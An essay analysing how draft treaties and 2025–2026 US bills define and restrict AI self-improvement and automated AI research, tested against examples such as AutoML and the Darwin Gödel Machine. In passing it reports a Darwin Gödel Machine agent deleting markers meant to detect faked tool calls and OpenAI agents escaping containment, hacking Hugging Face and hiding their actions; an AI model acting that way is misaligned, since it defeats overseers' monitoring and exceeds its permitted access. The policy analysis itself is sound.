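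It is less clear whether Article VIII covers building the agents themselves. A scaffold that lets a model plan and run training experiments is not a method of training. However, the article's opening words cover any research that would materially advance towards superintelligence, and the word "includes" before the list of categories suggests the list is not complete.

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on another safeguard, halting progress before any model can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, they write, the rules would have to cover running models as well as training them, which would require more invasive controls. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That view is harder to defend now that Claude writes most of the code Anthropic's engineers merge.

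Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check or support compliance, including scanning what people ask models to do, letting chips run only approved models, and preventing the development of models that can automate AI research. The last could be done, for example, by limiting code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and capping its score on tests of AI research ability. Scher concedes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

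### The limits on training runs

The agreement measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual sums that a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |

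Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Under the draft, any larger cluster must be in a declared facility and monitored. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can estimate a training run's FLOP before it begins but can learn the model's capabilities only afterwards. MIRI describes the thresholds as a gamble, because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take.

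The limits on training would become less effective over time without the limits on research. If methods kept improving threefold each year, in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Finding better methods also takes little hardware. According to Scher, researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s.

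The limits apply to each run, and the agreement's articles on definitions and training do not specify whether successive runs on one model are counted together. A laboratory's agents could put an existing model through ten rounds of training at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each. No round would need approval, but their total would be nine times the reporting threshold. MIRI acknowledges that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities.

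The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Article VIII also exempts specific applications, such as "scientific discovery". A model that designs good chemistry experiments may also design good machine-learning experiments. The exception would then depend on whether the work advances general abilities, which researchers may not know until they have finished.

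### Programs that train nothing

The agreement defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, such as its weights, so a program that leaves them unchanged cannot breach a compute threshold. The Darwin Gödel Machine used no training FLOP by this definition, although its agents became much better at programming tasks. The agreement lets people keep using older models, so they could keep improving those models in this way.

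Article VIII might still cover such work. The agreement's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, which suggests that scaffolds are exempt. The website's version of Article VIII uses that phrase, but the November version does not. The notes to the November version suggest that scaffolds are not exempt, because they describe the ban as intended to cover advances in inference (running a trained model).

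A hyperparameter tuner trains a model in each trial, and the agreement's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so a whole search may count as one run. A student who runs 200 ten-minute trials would use about 10²⁰ FLOP even on an H100, a hundredth of the reporting threshold. A laboratory that runs 200 trials of 10²⁰ FLOP each would use 2 × 10²² FLOP and need approval, though no single trial would need it on its own.

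A bank that uses AutoML to predict loan defaults is working on a specific application, which the agreement permits. A search for better language-model architectures is restricted if the gains are large enough. Runs above 10²² FLOP may also use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains, so developers could not use a newly discovered architecture in a larger model until the body had added it to the list. This would interrupt a self-improvement loop before a discovery reached a larger model, without requiring a legal definition of the loop.

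The agreement does not affect a compiler for ordinary programs, even one that compiles itself. A compiler for AI chips is harder to classify, because it neither designs a chip nor necessarily changes the number of operations in a training run, but it can make the chips perform them sooner. If a better compiler raised the utilisation of sixteen H100s from 50 to 75 per cent, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 months instead of two years. The regulator could restrict work on such a compiler on the ground that it undermines verification.

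### Leaving the boundary to a regulator

The Research Controls division can settle many of these doubts, because it answers researchers' questions, interprets the categories and can change them. It could correct a mistake in weeks, whereas the UK minister can add precursors but probably cannot narrow the definition of automated AI research. The division could also respond if researchers found a route to superintelligence that does not involve machine learning.

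According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the technical body can update most definitions, and only fundamental changes need a formal amendment. The United States and China, initially the only members of the Executive Council, can each veto an update. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body can immediately move the boundary of restricted research for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. Article VIII refers to Article III for the ordinary procedure, but Article III mistakenly omits Article VIII from its list of articles for which the body may propose new definitions.

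Research that is lawful one day could therefore be banned the next, and Article IX requires governments to punish banned research. The notes suggest that penalties may need to be severe, and Scher thinks they could include prison. Yet Article VIII sets no deadline for the division's answers, whereas even the failed New York bill set officials a deadline. Article VIII also does not require the division to publish its answers, and it does not protect researchers who rely on them.

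Article IX also requires a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, but it provides no immunity to the person who reports one. It allows officials to monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research. The Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* would also let them monitor those people's whereabouts.

US law would make rapid changes difficult. A significant federal rule ordinarily goes through up to 90 days of White House review, usually 30 to 60 days of public comment, and then up to 90 days of further review (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). These steps alone could take 240 days, so an emergency change would expire long before an ordinary rule could put it into effect. Agencies can skip some steps in emergencies or for foreign affairs, and Congress could waive others.

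The bans on publishing and teaching would also face a constitutional objection. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would lead to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume this to be unconstitutional unless publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb could do, but it has none yet for superintelligence. A licensing scheme would have a better chance in court, but one that restricts speech generally needs clear standards and prompt decisions, and Article VIII provides neither.

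Scher suggests that researchers at high-risk organisations register their plans in advance, so that the authorities can warn them before they accidentally break a rule. But Scher admits that nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to. Registration also does little for a student whom no authority has identified as high-risk. Delegation would be fairer if the division had to publish each change before anyone could be punished under it, and if its answers bound prosecutors. With those protections, a regulator would probably work better than a fixed definition, because the techniques change faster than a treaty can.

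### Objections to the research limits

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". They justify these ones by arguing that limits on computing power alone would still let AI improve through better algorithms. They hope the restrictions will do little damage outside AI, though they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also think their definition of AI may be too broad and want to make clear that it does not cover spellcheckers. Scher (2025) had already acknowledged in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

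In an online discussion of the draft, one sympathetic reader summarised the research limits as a committee that decides what counts as dangerous research and bans it. A co-author replied that the team had no good answers yet on the details of Article VIII. Scher's 2026 paper covers only how to check compliance and still does not specify which research to restrict.

Another critic in the discussion argued that banning AI research would slow safety work, because safety researchers benefit from experimenting on capable models with plenty of computing power. The critic preferred to work out which research is safe to do and continue with that. A defender of the draft replied that safety researchers could ask the international body for more computing power. The exception for safety evaluations supports this reply, but either the United States or China could veto a request. Scher and colleagues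 also reject a short pause in which AI systems do the safety research, since early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough. Their objection does not address the critic's concern about safety research by people. Some of that research also makes models more capable, so it could fall under Article VIII.

### The test programs under the agreement

| Program | Research limits in the November Article VIII | Limits on training runs |
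|---|---|---|
| Self-updating program | Not caught | Not caught |
| Self-compiling compiler | Not caught; unclear for a compiler for AI chips | Not caught |
| Hyperparameter tuner | Not caught when it tunes a model for one application | Caught only if the search passes 10²² FLOP |
| AutoML system | Unclear, because it depends on whether the search yields much better general-purpose models | Caught only above 10²² FLOP |
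| AutoGPT | Not caught, unless a user has it do restricted research | Not caught |
| BabyAGI (2023) | Not caught | Not caught |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Unclear, because it improves a scaffold and not a training method | Not caught |
| Laboratory research loop | Caught, whoever does the research | Caught when it trains a successor model |

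## Definitions before the US Congress, 2025 and 2026

MIRI's draft agreement leaves the hard cases to a technical body that can revise its own categories. Four texts before the US Congress instead try to write the danger into the definition, by describing what an AI system could do or what harm might follow. Their wording overlaps, but a system that meets the definition faces very different treatment under each:

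| Text | Words closest to self-improvement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | AI that could "independently modify or enhance its own functions" | Officials study it and advise Congress |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | The capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Sherman amendment, 2026 | "Recursively self-improving AI" | A wider meaning for a term in another bill |
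| Latta amendment, 2026 | "Autonomously improve" the capabilities of AI | Companies may cooperate without breaking antitrust law |

Representatives Brad Sherman and Bob Latta filed their amendments with the House Rules Committee in June 2026, as changes to a bill of more than a thousand pages. A filed amendment has no legal effect unless the committee allows a House vote on it, the House adopts it and it stays in the bill after negotiations with the Senate.

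### A definition that starts a study

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an AI testing programme in the Department of Energy. Under its definition, artificial superintelligence is AI that has all three of these characteristics, or that someone can easily modify to have them:

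1. It can operate on its own for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
3. It could change or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The third definition is the only one about self-modification, and its wording is tentative. It requires only that the AI "enable" software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" for changes that could plausibly escape control. Almost any coding agent with permission to edit its own scaffold would meet this definition.

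The word "enable" fits modern agents well. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model's weights never change, so a test of whether the model modifies itself would not cover the system, even though the model enables the software around it to rewrite its own functions. The word fits a laboratory's research loop less well, because the laboratory's agents can improve a successor without changing their own functions.

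The Darwin Gödel Machine is still not a superintelligence under the bill, because the bill also requires the second characteristic. That characteristic covers most domains, and the machine's best agent solved half of one set of programming problems. An AutoML system has none of the three characteristics.

The definition can be loose because no developer has to apply it; the bill's duties depend on computing power. Anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must join the programme and hand over code, data and weights on request, and may not release the system without doing so. The fine is at least $1 million a day. Sixteen H100 chips, which would take two years to reach MIRI's upper limit, would need about 200 years to reach this threshold, so the duties would not affect students. The Secretary of Energy can propose a different threshold, but it takes effect only if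 Congress approves it by joint resolution.

Officials would use the definition of superintelligence to advise Congress on how close the tested systems are to it, and on responses that could include nationalisation. Their yearly plan would also have to cover "automated AI development capabilities". The bill would therefore collect evidence on these questions, while the other three texts are written as if someone can already answer them.

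The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" even more broadly, to include any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or alters safety constraints without authorisation. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted the markers for detecting imitated tool calls did both. Read literally, the definition also covers a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one, because the first criterion has no minimum level of seriousness. This breadth, too, does little harm while officials use the term only to decide which incidents to study, but it would become a serious problem if a later law copied the definition into a ban.

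The bill has moved slowly. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the Senate committee considering the bill, became a cosponsor in March 2026, but says that opposition from the AI industry may still stop it.

### Superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493.

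The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, either of which is sufficient. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Neither definition mentions self-improvement.

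The introduced bill seems to set a higher bar for the first kind. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Suppose a system beats skilled people at 40 of 100 kinds of task and equals them at 20. It matches or exceeds them at 60, which is both a broad range and a majority, so it meets the wording in the summary and the second characteristic in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But it beats them at only 40, so it falls outside the introduced bill as Stan describes it.

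The examiners would also have to choose the 100 tasks and the people to compare the system with. A list of written examinations would favour current models, unlike a list of whole occupations. The average adult is much easier to outperform than a specialist. The result of applying a capability definition depends heavily on these choices, and a criminal court would have to make them after the developer had built the system.

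### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The phrase about easy modification prevents a laboratory from keeping a dangerous system lawful by switching off one ability, such as tool use, that a customer could switch back on. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses almost the same phrase to stop a developer from avoiding the third characteristic simply by locking the system's files.

Federal gun law has a similar provision, which treats a weapon as a firearm if someone can "readily" convert it to fire. Regulators judge this by factors such as the time, skill, equipment and money required. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied the law to some kits of gun parts. The opinion mentions a person who built a working gun from one of these kits in 21 minutes, having never seen the kit before.

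By comparison, the AI bill does not specify for whom a modification must be easy or which changes count as modification. A court would need to know both. A change that takes a laboratory an afternoon may be impossible for a customer. If further training counts as modification, a developer can turn almost any model into its successor, and only the word "easily" separates a lawful model from a banned one.

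A model might also become easy to modify without its developer doing anything, when someone else publishes a better scaffold for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold roughly tripled one model's score on programming tasks without changing the model's weights, and copying a published scaffold takes almost no money or effort.

Proof is also harder for AI. An investigator can show that a kit is readily convertible by converting one. The equivalent test here would be to build the superintelligence the law is supposed to prevent. If investigators stopped short of that and extrapolated, the case would rest on a forecast.

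The phrase matters most for a system that improves itself, because no person has to modify it. A system that could reach the banned level after running unattended for a week is easy to modify in the plainest sense. The bill's first definition could therefore cover a self-improving system well before it became superintelligent, even though the definition doesn't mention self-improvement.

But that depends on how the improvement would continue. In the feedback model described at the start, suppose a system is 30 points below the legal threshold and gains 10 points in its first round. If each gain is half the previous one, the total never reaches 20 and the system stays lawful. If each gain is one and a half times the previous one, the system passes the threshold in the third round, with a total gain of 47.5 points. The score after the first round is the same in both cases. A prosecutor who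 wanted to act at that point would have to prove the ratio between successive gains, which no test of the system's current ability can measure.

### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill addresses AI research more directly, through what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill. A precursor characteristic is one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, and it counts purely internal use by a company as deployment.

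The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and it also includes hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

The word "automate" has no qualifier, and Reason concludes that the ban would cover the systems frontier laboratories develop today. It points out that the sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The laboratories could respond that the bill refers to "the process" of research and development. On a strict reading, a system must be able to automate the whole process, and at OpenAI and Anthropic people still choose the research directions and decide on the large training runs.

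The ban's reach depends on whether automating one step of the research is enough, since AutoML automates only the choice of a model. If one step is enough, the ban covers a bank's AutoML package and probably a student's tuner, provided the tuner counts as AI. If only the whole process counts, the ban covers neither, but it may not cover the most advanced laboratories until their loops need no people. The alternative test, greatly accelerating research, gives a more sensible result, since a tuner does not greatly accelerate AI research and a laboratory's agents might, so a drafter could delete "automate or" with little loss.

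In November, METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to AI's help with research. A prosecutor could use this sort of evidence, but "greatly" has no numerical threshold. The evidence also covers a whole company, while the trait must belong to a system, so the prosecutor would still have to show which system produced the acceleration.

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own functions. The precursor test does not depend on a person's approval, so the researchers could not make the experiment lawful by approving each new agent, as they might under the UK bill. The trait also needs a limit like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's wording on circumventing control. Without one, it would cover a chat application that installs its own updates, because that is an AI system whose functions change.

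Under a trait test, a scaffold's status also depends on the model inside it. BabyAGI, the short script Nakajima wrote in 2023, is unchanged. It could do little research with GPT-4, but the combination of the script and a model that can run machine-learning experiments might have the first trait. The script's user could not know this without testing the model.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, and the sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, criminal liability extends to reckless violations. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means ignoring a substantial risk that one knows about. This standard is sensible for a trait test, because punishing only people who knew of a trait would give developers a reason not to test for it. Outside evaluators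 could still be liable. Unless the law exempts them, evaluators who receive a model's weights to look for a banned trait possess a banned system once they find it.

The bill separately pauses the development of systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, after which companies would need a charter from the department. The threshold is a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's and ten times MIRI's limit. Small projects avoid the pause but could still fall under the precursor ban, which depends on a system's traits rather than its training compute.

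Casar has since suggested something narrower. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Putting the first precursor trait in a separate bill would not supply the missing definition, because that trait is a capacity. A laboratory that used a capable model only for medical research would break the law, even though it had no self-improvement loop. A summary of a Forbes column also mentions an "Autonomous Development Moratorium Act", but the name alone does not show how its drafter would define the activity.

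The broader bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti writes. Some groups that share its aims have also not fully backed it. In Roll Call, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting superintelligence but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Self-improvement as a sign of ambition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, filed on 18 June, is the only one of the four that uses the phrase "recursively self-improving AI", but it does not define it. The amendment expands an existing term, which it identifies only by its position at page 1082, line 9 of the larger bill, to include "an artificial intelligence process that may possess" any of several kinds of property. One kind is "indicator properties of ambition", such as misalignment, recursively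 self-improving AI, hacking and "verifiable deception to achieve uncontrollable goals".

The effect of a loose addition to the definition depends on how the larger bill uses the term. The addition gives officials more to read if they have to report on systems that meet the definition, but it could stop a project if the term triggers a restriction. This is hard for anyone outside Congress to see when an amendment works by page and line number, because its text doesn't show which duty it expands.

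Sherman links self-improvement to ambition because he worries that AI will stop being a tool in human hands and become a "creature" with its own objectives. He gives this reason in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office's description of another of his proposals. A 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro supports the link. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to improve itself, because a more capable system is more likely to reach the goal.

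However, the argument infers self-improvement from ambition, while the amendment needs to infer ambition from self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its scaffold because researchers built a loop that tells it to. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training slightly cheaper because Google engineers chose that task. Neither case is evidence that the system wanted anything. Hacking is also weak evidence of ambition. Axios describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. They showed at least two of the listed properties, but their purpose was to find the answers to an assignment.

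The words "may possess" weaken the test further, because an official need only think it possible that a system has the property. The Darwin Gödel Machine would probably qualify, because it satisfies the looser tests of recursion. An AutoML system should not qualify, because the models it chooses do not improve the search. The word "process" helps the definition cover the laboratory. A company can truthfully say that no single system in its research loop improves itself, but it would find it harder to deny that the loop is a process.

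Sherman filed a companion amendment, also titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would express Congress's view that the government should work with frontier companies on controlling AI's ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or its own goals. Such statements are not binding, so their vagueness is harmless. Self-improvement is not on the list, which suggests that Sherman is mainly concerned with motives and treats improvement as one sign of them.

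### A definition that gives permission

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, used a definition for the opposite purpose. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and good motives are not necessarily a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an agreement among engineers not to compete on price. Two AI laboratories that agreed to pause their research loops might therefore face a lawsuit.

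The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information and help about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first give written notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission.

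The definition of a covered risk has six branches. The first three cover AI that could substantially help to develop weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber weapons, disrupt critical infrastructure, or substantially reduce people's ability to oversee and shut down the AI. The fourth covers AI that could "autonomously improve", or substantially help the autonomous improvement of AI's capabilities, "in a manner that creates a reasonable risk" of one of the first three harms. The last two concern hostile states and stolen or compromised models.

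Suppose two laboratories notice their agents choosing new training methods faster than anyone can review them. They agree to stop using agents for that work for three months, and they send the notice. If a rival or a customer sues, the laboratories must prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. A broad definition helps them. If it also covered a harmless AutoML project, no one would face prison as a result, and the laboratories would be allowed to discuss that project.

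An overinclusive definition can still be abused. A group of companies could agree to hold back a cheap new model that threatened their profits and claim that they feared it would improve itself. Latta's amendment says that its protection for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it does not apply that rule to its protection for coordinated delays, which is easier to abuse. For delays, the main checks are the notice and the power of federal officials to seek an injunction. The notices are exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn of an agreement.

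A vague exemption discourages people from cooperating in lawful ways, just as a vague ban discourages lawful work. Courts also interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, and this amendment puts the burden of proof on the companies. A cautious lawyer might advise a laboratory not to rely on the fourth branch until a court has interpreted it.

### What "autonomously improve" has to add

Latta's amendment uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which many federal laws use. The definition lists five kinds of system or technique. The first covers systems that work in unpredictable conditions without significant human oversight, or that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". Others cover neural networks, machine learning and software agents that pursue goals.

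A photo sorter counts as AI under federal law partly because it improves, so it would be odd if the same fact made it a system that improves autonomously. American courts generally try to read a statute so that every word adds meaning, and "autonomously improve" would add none if it meant only learning from data.

The phrase could add a requirement of initiative, meaning that AI improves autonomously when it chooses what to change or which data to learn from. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes such choices. A photo sorter does not, because an engineer decides when to expose it to new photographs and the training program then adjusts its weights by a fixed rule. An AutoML system is a borderline case because it makes choices without supervision, but only from options that a person has listed.

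The older definition also refers to a system improving its own performance, whereas the amendment refers to improving the capabilities of artificial intelligence, without requiring that they be the system's own. The amendment therefore covers agents that train a successor. It also covers a language model that repairs another program's tuning script, if the repair substantially helps an improvement that is itself autonomous. This wording avoids the question of what counts as "self", which is a problem for the Beijing statement and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

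The condition about harm narrows the definition more than either addition does. It excludes a bank's AutoML package, because a better forecast of loan defaults creates no reasonable risk of a weapon or a loss of control. It would normally exclude the Darwin Gödel Machine too. The agent that removed its markers is a less clear case, because the removal reduced the developers' ability to monitor the system, which is the third harm. The effect on one small experiment was probably not "substantial", but a laboratory that saw the same behaviour in its strongest agents could reasonably rely on the amendment when it called a competitor.

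### Too late or too much

Latta's fourth branch combines an activity with a consequence. The bans mostly choose one or the other, and each choice attracts a standard objection.

Lawyers object that a ban defined by outcomes acts too late. The second Sanders-Casar definition, a system able to disempower humanity, matches the feared outcome exactly, but nobody can safely test for that ability. If the system used it, there might be no courts left to enforce the ban. The definition also gives little guidance to developers who want to comply, because it describes the finished system and not the experiments that lead to it. Prosecutors could charge an attempt, but an attempt usually requires intent, and a laboratory can truthfully say that it meant to build a better assistant.

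Delay in discovering an outcome makes this worse, because an outcome rule cannot operate until somebody notices the outcome. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach by its agents.

One objection to a ban defined by activities is that it catches too much, since harmless and dangerous projects share most of their steps. The UK bill's treatment of a student running autoresearch overnight is an example. Reason makes a similar objection to the Sanders-Casar precursors, which it says punish systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The objection is persuasive against the word "automate", but as a general principle it would also rule out laws against possessing explosives without a licence, which punish people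 who have not yet hurt anyone.

Which objection matters more depends partly on whether the harm can be repaired. A law based on harm is better if courts and engineers could repair the damage from a runaway research loop, because it punishes only people who cause harm. If the damage would be permanent, a legislature has to act earlier and accept that it will restrict some harmless work. Sanders and Casar take the second view, which leads them to propose penalties they compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

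It also matters how much warning a test would give. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 100 points, the law bans systems that score 80 or more, and a regulator tests every three months. A system that scores 79 passes. If it improves by 10 per cent before the next test, it scores about 87, and the regulator stops it in time. If it improves by 50 per cent, it reaches about 118, and the regulator finds out only after it has become dangerous. A capability threshold therefore works well when progress is slow but badly for the accelerating loop that most worries its supporters. They could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more ordinary systems, which raises the same objection as activity rules.

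According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but this is not a full answer either. Removal may be possible for something like knowledge of a particular weapon. The ability to do AI research, however, consists largely of writing good code and designing good experiments, and removing those skills would make a model much less useful.

A drafter could use Latta's combination in a ban by prohibiting autonomous improvement that creates a reasonable risk of the listed harms. Such a ban would not cover the student or the bank. But liability would depend heavily on the word "reasonable", because researchers disagree about how risky the laboratories' current loops are, and a jury would have to choose between them. The combination is better suited to a duty to notify a regulator than to an offence that carries 20 years in prison.

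### The test programs under the four texts

| Program | Hawley-Blumenthal "superintelligence" | Sanders-Casar precursor traits | Sherman's added wording | Latta's improvement clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating program | Not caught | Not caught, unless it is an AI system and any change to its functions counts | Not caught | Not covered |
| Self-compiling compiler | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not covered |
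| Hyperparameter tuner | Not caught | Unclear, because it automates one step of research | Not caught | Not covered |
| AutoML system | Not caught | Unclear, for the same reason | Not caught | Not covered in ordinary use |
| AutoGPT | Not caught | Depends on the model inside | Unclear, because it "may" be able to hack | Not covered in ordinary use |
| BabyAGI (2023) | Not caught | Depends on the model inside | Not caught | Not covered |
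| Darwin Gödel Machine | Not caught, because its abilities are too narrow | Caught | Caught if its loop counts as recursive | Probably not covered, because the risk is too small |
| Laboratory research loop | Unclear, but testing duties apply above 10²⁶ operations | Caught, unless "automate" means the whole process and the speed-up is not great | Caught | Covered, so laboratories could agree to slow it down |

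## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI development

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a court would have to decide when an AI system "greatly" accelerates AI research. Other proposals use a measurement instead, such as the share of research that AI carries out, the pace at which a company's models improve, or how well a model predicts text. With a measurement, a court would not have to decide what "self" or "autonomous" means. But someone has to take the measurement, and AI companies hold nearly all the data needed.

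### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

On 31 August 2026, US Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a bill to collect such measurements. The phrase "self-improving" appears only in the bill's title. Its operative clauses refer to the capability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of an artificial intelligence system". American courts may consult a title when a word is ambiguous, but a title cannot override plain text, so the longer phrase determines what the bill covers.

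That phrase covers agents that train a successor model, because the system under development can be any AI system. It applies even if the gains don't feed back into the system that makes them and no one is in danger. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track capabilities that "might contribute to scientific research and development breakthroughs", which sounds more like a benefit than a risk.

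The sponsors are worried, though. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, presents the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

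The bill works through the voluntary agreements under which NIST tests companies' models before release:

1. NIST's director decides which AI systems count as frontier systems.
2. The director may not sign an agreement to test such a system unless its developer promises to disclose, on request, how far it used AI to build the system.
3. The director can request, for example, a metric that the company already keeps, an estimate of how much AI use went ahead "without human review", and the method behind the estimate.
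4. The test itself must cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously.

The prohibition in step 2 binds the director, not the company. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), from Rep. Harrigan's office, emphasises that the bill creates no new mandates. A company that dislikes the condition can decline to sign, and the government would then lose both the test and the data.

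The bill also covers only models being prepared for release. A laboratory could keep its strongest model for internal research and submit a weaker one that it sells. If asked, it would have to disclose how much the internal model helped to build the weaker one, but not how it built the internal model. Whitesides's office points out that the public does not always see a laboratory's most advanced systems.

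### Loose words and incomparable answers

The bill does not define "facilitate" or "human review". A chatbot that corrects a comment in the training code facilitates development, and so does a tuning program that picks the learning rate, if it counts as AI. Similar breadth in the UK bill exposes a student to a life sentence, but here it only makes a company's answer longer.

Loose words can still spoil the answers. Suppose that a laboratory accepts 1,000 changes to its code in a month, and that some of them launch experiments:

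| Who wrote and read the change | Changes | Lines of code | Share of computing for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it and a person read it | 300 | 60,000 | 20% |
| AI wrote it and no person read it | 500 | 10,000 | 70% |
| A person wrote it | 200 | 30,000 | 10% |

The laboratory could truthfully report that 10, 50 or 70 per cent of the work went ahead without human review, depending on how it measured. The bill sensibly lets the director request the method, but it does not require companies to use the same one, so two laboratories with identical practices could report very different figures. A company could also stop keeping a metric it would rather not hand over, though the director could still request an estimate.

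Anthropic has proposed its own measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. It plans to embed outside evaluators with about the same access as its internal risk teams. That would give the evaluators more access than the bill lets NIST request, but only while Anthropic chooses to allow it.

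### Why a share of the work is a poor threshold

A high AI share does not mean that research is moving faster. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value, because people give AI tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an agent takes an hour to make ten charts that would each take a researcher an hour by hand. If the researcher needed only two of them, the useful gain is closer to double than tenfold.

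Other parts of the job also limit the gain. A simple example comes from a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues do not share. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and every project needs both in the same proportion, even instant coding could only double their output.

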